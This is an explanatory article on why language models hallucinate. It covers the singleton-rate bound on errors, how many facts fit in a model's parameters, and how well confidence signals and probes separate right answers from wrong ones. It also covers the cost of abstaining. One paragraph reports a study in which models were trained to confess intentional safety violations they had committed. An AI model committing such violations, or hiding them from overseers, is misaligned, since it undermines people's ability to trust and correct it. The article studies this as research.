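The theorem that made headlines is about arbitrary facts. In its setup, each person has one correct birthday, chosen at random, and each of N training examples pairs a person with either their birthday or "I don't know".

The proof in the supplement to the *Nature* paper has a neat trick. A missing person's birthday has no connection with anything in the training data, so one can imagine choosing it after training has finished. The judge then does no better than a coin toss, on average, for people whose birthdays are missing. Its misclassification rate for them is 50%, which doubles to 100%. The overall error rate is therefore about as high as the probability that a question concerns a missing birthday, and Turing's method estimates this by the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability:

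error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The next correction allows for luck in which examples end up in the training data (ln is the natural logarithm). Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. With δ set to zero, the full formula gives these numbers:

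| Training examples | Subtract for valid responses | Subtract for luck | Error rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 32.9 points | no bound |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

"At least 20%" is an approximation for very large samples, since the bound is only 19.5% even with unlimited data. The sample size counts only examples about birthdays, not all the text on the web.

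The theorem also shows that nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate. A program could memorise every birthday it sees, guess evenly among the dates for everyone else, and say "I don't know" about each person as often as the training text does. It would be perfectly calibrated, and its error rate would be at most 21.2% with a million examples and 20.1% with a hundred million.

This program also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. The program learns how often writers decline to give a certain person's birthday, which depends on what the writers know. To avoid errors, it would have to decline whenever the birthday is missing from its own records.

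The 20% is only an illustration, and neither paper measures the singleton rate of a real training corpus. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches might be singletons. They expect to find one-off facts in sources like public meeting notes, and they note that developers work hard to remove duplicates from training text. Adding more text may not lower the singleton rate much, because in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

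### Capitals and invented references

Every country capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate for capitals is zero. The formula then gives a negative minimum error rate, which places no limit on how accurate a model can be. Models rarely get capitals wrong in practice, although the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Rarity shouldn't cause errors in references to books and papers either, because a paper's title usually appears on its author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have been fined for citing cases that a chatbot made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity, since a model's parameters have to hold much more than titles. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors more generally to poor models, which can't represent the facts well or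 haven't fitted them well.

A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, is a clear example of a poor model. It predicts each word from only the two before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model can't tell them apart and gets at least half of the completions wrong. Repeating the sentences in the training text wouldn't fix this. Current models have trouble counting the letters in a word for a similar reason, because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

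### What post-training can change

Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not show that hallucination is inevitable, though their title may suggest it does. The result applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated.

Suppose the training text always gives a date when somebody asks for a birthday, and post-training teaches the model to say "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know the birthday. The model then gives that answer far more often than it appears in the text, which makes δ large, so the bound allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues accept that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated" in this sense. The confidence such a model states could still be perfectly calibrated.

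Some evidence suggests that post-training has this effect. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less calibrated after post-training, and Kalai and Vempala say this fits their account. But OpenAI used a multiple-choice test, which measured something different from the calibration in the theorem.

The theorem does not settle whether a real model can identify which birthdays it lacks. The memorising program can because it keeps a list, but a neural network has no such list.

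### Testing the singleton relationship

Kalai and colleagues say that follow-up work "largely corroborates" the link between singletons and errors. They cite *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), which appeared in *PNAS* in February 2026 and lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

Miao and Kearns first trained very simple models on film records. Each record lists an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and the models chose each item based only on the one before it. Every training set had 10,000 records, but the researchers varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false records that the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it. But one can't infer a model's error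 rate from the singleton rate alone.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies whose singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again produced fewer hallucinations when the singleton rate was lower.

These results support the theory less firmly than they might seem to. The training sets were all the same size, so those with more repetition also contained fewer different facts, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. The film models also produce false records by combining parts of real ones, partly because the models are poor. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that they treat the bound as a guide and don't try to estimate its coefficients.

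In a more surprising experiment, they deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In T5-small, hallucinations fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucinations stayed high. One would expect this drop if calibration forces a model to guess, since the repetition moves probability from unfamiliar statements to well-learned ones. In GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. The GPT-2 results matter because current chatbots are built more like GPT-2 than like T5.

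### How much fits in the parameters

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, and recording one date out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of imaginary people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The researchers chose nearly all of these at random so that the model had to memorise them. Given the number of possible values for each attribute, storing one person's attributes takes about 47 bits.

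Allen-Zhu and Li found that, after enough training, language models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The models could use these facts to answer questions, not just repeat memorised sentences. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or the attributes of about 300 million imaginary people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

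But the model stored 2 bits per parameter only when it was shown each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording. With 100 showings, it stored 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 showings per fact, though only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. So a model can fail to store rare facts even when it has room for them, and a singleton gets far fewer than 100 showings.

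In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many bits the model saved in describing the strings. The total rose as they added data, then levelled off when the model was full. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number evidently depends on what the model has to memorise, so 2 bits is a better guide for facts than 3.6.

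Even at the higher figure, a model can store only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of the size of the text. Much of the text is repetitive, so the model may keep a larger share of the facts than that, but it clearly can't keep everything. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised details until they were full and then increasingly learned general patterns instead.

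In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues published *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, which challenges the idea that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned their settings too little. They showed small models each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the narrowest model that could learn a whole set of facts perfectly. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

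This doesn't mean that a chatbot could store exponentially more than people thought, because the parameter count in that comparison leaves out the embedding table. That table holds a list of numbers for every entity and relation, so it grows along with the set of facts. Random facts can't be compressed, so as the sets get larger, most of the information has to be in the table. A chatbot's embedding table doesn't grow this way, because its vocabulary doesn't gain a new token for every person it reads about. The point about training time may well be right, but 40,000 showings don't help with facts that the text mentions only once.

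### Bigger models and rarer facts

In real models, both size and repetition matter. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a model whose training text is public, so researchers can count how often a fact appears. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it correctly. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

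Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the two factors for references, a case the singleton theorem doesn't explain. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automatic service, which Smith co-founded, checked whether the references were real. People rechecked 288 of them and found that the service had rejected some real references but had not accepted any fakes.

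For 16 models with known sizes, the quality of the references, scored from 0 to 1, followed an S-shaped curve. The position on the curve is

1.48 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.46 × log₁₀(works on the topic) − 5.19

and a position of zero means a quality of 0.5. By this formula, a topic with a tenth as many publications needs a model about twice as large for the same quality. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation, and the rest presumably comes from differences in training and other things that the formula leaves out.

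The errors also changed with model size. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different years. Qwen3 8B cited someone called Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models recalled more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This fits Kalai and Vempala's guess that limited capacity causes invented references, but doesn't prove it, because nobody varied the training text while keeping the model the same.

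Models need to be much larger to score as well on rare topics as on common ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with only 32 publications in the database. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their published coefficients, which are rounded, give closer to 33 trillion, and both figures are far outside the sizes they tested. Even so, the trend suggests that making models bigger is a very slow way to get rid of errors about obscure topics.

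*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no sign that better training methods have made up for this by packing more facts into the same number of parameters. Li, of the company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had improved a lot at reasoning.

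Part of the close fit with model size comes from how Li chose the questions. He dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which favours questions that bigger models do better on. This selection affects the finding about newer models less. That finding also makes sense, because a model can learn a better method for solving equations but can't work out the year a small museum opened.

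### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. They report that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts they tested, and that many errors previously attributed to missing knowledge were failures of recall. Letting the model reason before answering corrected a substantial share of these errors.

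This changes how to read the results on size and frequency, because Smith and Li score only the answers and so don't separate failures of storage from failures of retrieval. Some errors that look like a lack of space may come from poor retrieval, which developers can fix without a larger model. But a model that stores nearly all the facts in one test can still lack many others, and reasoning can't recover a stranger's birthday if the parameters don't contain it.

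## How well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A model that hasn't stored a stranger's birthday can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. To do that without also withholding the birthdays it has stored, it needs a signal that is high for its right answers and low for its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never have a signal that completely separates the two. They think most progress on factual questions has come from putting more facts into models, and much less from making models better at recognising which facts they lack.

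They don't claim to have proved this, so the argument depends on how well existing signals separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Published scores for these signals range from no better than chance to nearly perfect, and much depends on which scores would hold for obscure facts.

### What a confidence score has to do

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and a random one 0.5. Psychologists use the same measure to study how well people judge their own answers, according to *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a collection of answers and stated confidence from 33 frontier models.

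The perfectly calibrated model that states 60% confidence in every answer has an AUROC of only 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

Calibration can also be fixed without improving discrimination. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had an open model, Qwen3-14B, rate its own answers to trivia questions. The ratings were badly calibrated, so the researchers fitted a formula that converts each rating into a more realistic probability. The Brier score, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, fell from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the formula kept the answers in the same order.

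Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at three levels of confidence, all perfectly calibrated:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 75% | 300 | 225 | 75 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 755 | 245 |

The AUROC here is about 0.77. If the developer wants at most 5% of the answers given to be wrong, the model can give only the first group, exactly 5% of which is wrong. It has to withhold the other 600 answers, 375 of which are right, so it loses about half of its 755 correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss the utility tax.

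A calibrated model could withhold all its wrong answers without losing any right ones only if it had 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one. This is hard to achieve because some of the answers at 50% may be guesses between two half-remembered dates, and there need not be any difference in the model between the guesses that turn out right and those that turn out wrong. The correct answers that a cautious model withholds therefore include some lucky guesses as well as things it knew.

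### The simulated cost of fewer errors

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers are lost when a model withholds answers to reduce its error rate. They generated 25,000 imaginary answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong. They chose the distributions to resemble the confidence that other researchers had found in real models, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. With the resulting AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant losing 52% of the correct answers. They estimate that the loss would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and under 5% only at 0.95 or above.

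The appendix defines the error rate as the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, including those it declines to answer in the total. When 52% of the correct answers are lost, the model answers 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong, not 5%. On the same two curves, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean losing about 97% of the correct ones.

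That figure depends on how many errors the chosen curve puts at the very top of the confidence scale, so it isn't a forecast for real models. The 1,000 answers in the table have only a slightly higher AUROC, yet meeting the stricter target with them means giving up just half of the right answers, because fewer of their most confident answers are wrong. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a strict target depends mostly on the few most confident errors. Yona and colleagues recognise this and recommend that researchers plot the entire trade-off instead of quoting an AUROC.

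The share of correct answers lost also depends on the starting error rate. GPT-5 got nearly half of its attempted SimpleQA answers wrong. If half the simulated answers were wrong at the start, then on the same curves, reducing wrong answers to 5% of all questions would mean losing about 71% of the correct ones. The 52% figure is therefore best read as an illustration that a model with a respectable AUROC can still lose many of its correct answers.

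### Where the score comes from

The easiest signal to compute is token probability. A model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, so software can record how likely the chosen tokens were (perplexity summarises this for a whole passage) or how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives (entropy). Both measures mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. A model that splits its probability between "NYC" and "New York City" looks uncertain, even though either would be right.

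Another option is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. Instead of reading the model's written reply, researchers often compare the probabilities of the next token being "True" or "False", a measure called P(True). Qwen3-14B's score of 0.779 came from this method, but the same model scored 0.648 on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

Asking a model the same question several times shows how much its answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning, so "NYC" and "New York City" count as one. If p is the share of answers in a group, semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, eight of one kind and two of another give 0.50, and ten different ones give 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would get the maximum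 for three answers. Yona and colleagues report that semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task in Farquhar's study.

A probe uses the model's internal activations instead of its output. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. To train the probe, researchers collect answers, label them right or wrong, and fit a weight for each of these numbers. The probe then multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error. Once trained, it takes almost no compute to run.

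Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. They also built a stronger version that trains small additions to the model's own layers, called adapters. Here are their AUROC scores for two Llama models, with 8 billion parameters first and 70 billion second:

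| Signal | Short trivia answers | Long factual answers | Long medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.91 |

On trivia, simple token entropy beat the linear probe for the smaller model. On long answers, output signals such as token entropy did much worse, probably because a long passage can continue in many acceptable ways without any fact being in doubt. The probes' performance dropped far less. They also did as well on medical prompts as on general ones despite having no medical training data, which is good evidence that they detect something more general than the topics they were trained on.

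Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the long answers using web search. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, it caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The scores are therefore somewhat rough, and errors in the labels may have made the probes less accurate. Even the best probe caught only about 70% of the invented items in long answers when the researchers allowed it to flag 10% of the genuine ones.

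These probes also may not measure a model's awareness of its own errors. A probe trained on one model did nearly as well on another model's text, usually within 0.02 to 0.04. All the probes did better on text from smaller models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because larger models state true facts that the smaller model doing the checking hasn't stored. The probes seem to pick up whether a text matches what the model has stored, more than signs of its own uncertainty. That may not matter for catching errors, but it means a probe is limited by the gaps in its model's knowledge.

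### Errors made with high confidence

In the 1,000-answer example, 20 of the 400 answers at 95% confidence are wrong, and no confidence threshold can remove them without also removing the 380 right ones. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found such confident errors in real models, and take them as evidence that even a model's internal activations often lack the information needed to spot a falsehood.

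In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Repeating the question would mostly produce "BMW" again, so semantic entropy would be low despite the error. Self-rating didn't help either, since P(True) was 0.98 for both "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses".

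Missing facts should be easier to catch than misconceptions. A model that has never seen a person's birthday tends to guess many different dates, which repeated sampling reveals. But a misconception repeated in the training text is often stored in the same way as a truth, so the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Errors about obscure facts are still hard to catch, probably because the model's right answers about them are uncertain too. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which they consider close to the case of rare facts, and that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions.

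Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess to misconduct. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to admit intentional safety violations but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that training can't make a model report errors it doesn't internally represent. That would explain the result, but it could also be that the models represent these errors and haven't learned to connect them with what they write. Confessing to a hallucination may also take quite different skills from confessing to a violation, because a model that breaks a rule has the rule in its instructions, while a model that gives a wrong birthday has nothing comparable to check against.

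### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

The rest of the Volvo example favours the second explanation. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states and used it to score the candidate answers. "Volvo Buses" got 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW" 0.024, and both correct answers ranked above all four wrong ones. Gemma's internal activations therefore contained information that was missing from its output and its self-rating.

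To find out how common this is, they took about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added the true answer if it hadn't come up. For each question, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scored higher. The probe did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

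This is the best evidence that a model has information about which of its answers are right. Yona and colleagues accept that better probes may ease the trade-off, but they doubt that a model represents truth in the same way across all rare facts.

Hidden knowledge in this sense only involves ranking answers to the same question, while abstention also requires comparing answers across questions. Suppose a probe scores the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8 on an easy question, and 0.4 and 0.3 on a hard one. It ranks the answers correctly for both questions. But if the model gives the wrong answer to the easy question and the right answer to the hard one, the wrong answer has twice the score of the right one. Even in the Volvo example, a rule that withheld every answer scoring below 0.5 would withhold the correct answer.

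The practical gain was also modest. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers manually added true answers that were missing from the samples, but this requires already knowing the answers.

Probes also do better in comparisons across questions, though by a smaller margin. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes a study in which a classifier on one model's hidden states scored 0.85 on one set of questions, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74.

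Combining all the signals in a model's output may recover much of what a probe finds. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector that used the question, the answer's text, the token probabilities, the agreement between samples and the stated confidence, and then added hidden states. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on cybersecurity tasks. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 when the models had to recall the codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. These gains are small, so a probe that easily beats semantic entropy on its own may add little to a detector that already uses several output signals.

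### How a model comes to answer or abstain

Earlier work by other researchers, which Obeso and colleagues summarise, found patterns of activation that correspond to whether a model has information about an entity, such as a person. These patterns also affect whether the model attempts a question or abstains.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first token, the researchers compared the score of the strongest token that would begin an answer with that of the strongest token that would begin an abstention. The difference predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

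They then attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's components (its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP sublayers, which transform each token separately). They trained the gates to make the model answer answerable questions and abstain on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates open, and in another they pushed them all shut. Most gates moved as pushed. The components whose gates did not, typically about 5% of the total, make up what Nguyen and colleagues call the circuit.

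Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. As a result, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activations chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and it also worked on test sets it hadn't seen. So at least sometimes, a model fails to abstain even though it contains information that should have prevented the failure, and developers could plausibly fix this by training.

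But the average AUROC of 0.81 in this study is for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which either have no definite answer or come with a passage that leaves the answer out. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that whether a question is answerable and whether an answer is correct are different things, and that no single signal captures both. For example, a question about Adam Kalai's birthday has a definite answer that the model lacks, so a circuit that recognises impossible questions could let a wrong date through.

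### Scores near perfect

Several published AUROC scores are higher than 0.95, a level that Yona and colleagues describe as far above any method reported for knowledge-intensive tasks. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), for example, reports 0.984 and 0.986 for two small models on the HaluEval test.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that four of the six test sets it examined, including HaluEval, put the correct answer and a false one into the model's input. The wording of the two differs in regular ways, and a simple measure of text similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without access to the model. A probe that scores 0.98 on HaluEval may therefore be detecting the style of the false answers, so the *MultiHaluDet* scores aren't evidence that a model can recognise its own errors.

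The same problem at least partly affects another result. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that probes beat sampling methods by at least 0.367 in all twelve combinations of model and test set, with no sampling method above 0.55. One of the test sets was TruthfulQA, where text similarity alone scores 0.69. Sampling scores well above 0.55 in most other studies, so a good part of the gap probably comes from how the tests were built.

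Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tried 22 methods on two test sets without this flaw. On HaluBench, which has questions from several fields, the best probes reached about 0.91 for the main model, while methods that learn without labels scored near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether a model sticks to the documents it receives, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. RAGTruth doesn't test recall, so it doesn't bear directly on the conjecture, but the results show that a probe can work well on one kind of error and fail on another.

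A detector can also score high when its test data repeats material from its training data. In the cybersecurity test, the code that Qwen produced was enough by itself to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.98. Li and colleagues allowed the same codes to appear in both sets, so the detector could probably learn which fake codes the model often invents, but that doesn't help it recognize new ones.

Obeso and colleagues' AUROC of 0.98 on trivia is more convincing because the model wrote the answers itself. Their training data included other questions from the same trivia collection, but probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05. If an AUROC of 0.95 or more makes the tax negligible, this model should be able to drop most of its wrong trivia answers while keeping nearly all the right ones. The conjecture looks wrong on this test.

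### Rare facts and new domains

Trivia questions are mostly about well-known things, and the probes did much worse on SimpleQA, whose questions are about much more obscure ones. Obeso and colleagues had the larger Llama model stop and abstain whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They call this tradeoff impractical for real use. Their result, from one of the strongest methods available, is close to what Yona and colleagues' simulation suggests.

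A model can have some ability to tell which questions about obscure facts it will get right. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested models on AA-Omniscience, another set of questions about rare facts. One model got 22.3% right when it had to answer every question. When it could reflect and abstain, it got 44.6% of the questions it attempted right. It had clearly identified many of its errors, but more than half of the answers it kept were still wrong. On very hard science questions, the same option barely raised accuracy, from 8.7% to 9.5%.

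A signal can also lose its calibration on new questions while still ranking answers fairly well. Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. This raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852 on trivia, and from 0.648 to 0.787 on NQ-Open, which was not used in training. When they released only answers with an estimated probability of being correct above 85%, 11.3% of the released answers were wrong on trivia and 33.8% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open figure rests on only about 21 answers in each of three runs, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. Even so, the error rate on NQ-Open was far above the 15% maximum that the threshold implies.

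In medicine, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports AUROC scores of 0.767 to 0.863 for probes on several models, below the 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues found for medical answers. Results therefore differ within one field, depending on the models, the probe and what counts as an error.

For obscure facts, the evidence supports a weaker version of the conjecture, that none of these methods has separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to filter out errors without losing many correct answers. It doesn't show that the limit is fundamental. The experiments on internal activations used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the evidence of hidden knowledge suggests that models could be made somewhat better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A more direct test would train a probe on one set of subjects and plot how many correct answers it keeps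 at each error rate on rare facts about other subjects. If it kept nearly all of them at a 5% error rate, Yona and colleagues would be wrong about rare facts, which matter most to their argument.

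## What it costs to answer only when confident

Developers who want fewer errors about obscure facts have to decide how many correct answers they will give up to avoid each error. If they know how bad an error is, they can use a simple rule to decide, and researchers have tried several ways to get models to follow it.

### The rule and the curve

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

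With no penalty for errors, the model should always answer. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 points raises the confidence threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Terven and colleagues credit C. K. Chow with formalising this trade-off in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems that can reject inputs they can't classify. They use the same rule on a different scale: a correct answer earns 1 − τ, an error loses τ, and the model should answer when p is above τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85, so L is about 5.7.

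Raising the threshold lowers both coverage and errors, and plotting one against the other gives an error-coverage curve (often called a risk-coverage curve). The 1,000 calibrated answers from the earlier example, with 400 at 95% confidence, 300 at 75% and 300 at 50%, give three points on such a curve:

| Answers given | Coverage | Share of given answers that are wrong | Correct answers lost | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 9 |
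|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% group only | 40% | 5.0% | 375 | 360 | 200 |
| 95% and 75% groups | 70% | 13.6% | 150 | 510 | −250 |
| All | 100% | 24.5% | 0 | 510 | −1,450 |

When L is 1, it makes no difference whether the model gives the answers in the 50% group. When L is 9, it should give only the answers in the 95% group, and answering everything is far worse than saying nothing. The right amount of abstention therefore depends on L, even for one model and one set of questions.

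Better discrimination gives the model a better curve, but a threshold puts the model at the intended point on that curve only if its confidence is well calibrated. If the answers labelled 95% were right only 80% of the time, a developer with L = 9 would release them and lose points on average.

### Thresholds in practice

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a method that needs no training. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer a question and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average rating reaches the threshold, it answers using the pieces it accepted, and otherwise it abstains. Şenol tried this with 11 models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These are the average results, as shares of all questions:

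| Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 100% | 87.2% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 83.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 87.6% | 78.7% | 8.9% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed almost nothing, presumably because the models seldom gave average ratings in that range. At 0.9, the method reduced wrong answers by 3.9 points and right answers by 8.5. It is therefore useful only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Similarly, Şenol classed 69% of the abstentions as lost value. Some of the change may come from the different prompt rather than from abstention, since the models also had to reason about the question in a new way.

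In experiments on Qwen3-14B, Terven and colleagues compared the model's own rating of its answers, after calibration, with the separately trained judge, which had a higher AUROC. At a threshold of 65%, both methods released answers to about 40% of the trivia questions, but 23.0% of the answers released by self-rating were wrong, compared with 16.2% for the judge. At 85%, self-rating released answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions, while the judge released answers to 21% of them. A fairly small gain in AUROC therefore greatly increased the number of questions the model could answer at the stricter threshold.

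On NQ-Open, where the probabilities calibrated on trivia were too high, every method scored below zero on average across the two thresholds, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have done.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal abstention sets the threshold to guarantee a limit on errors, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The developer picks a limit, such as 10%, and collects calibration questions with known answers. A standard version of the method adds one to the number of wrong answers released, as a safety margin, and one to the number of questions. It then uses the lowest threshold at which the first total is at most 10% of the second.

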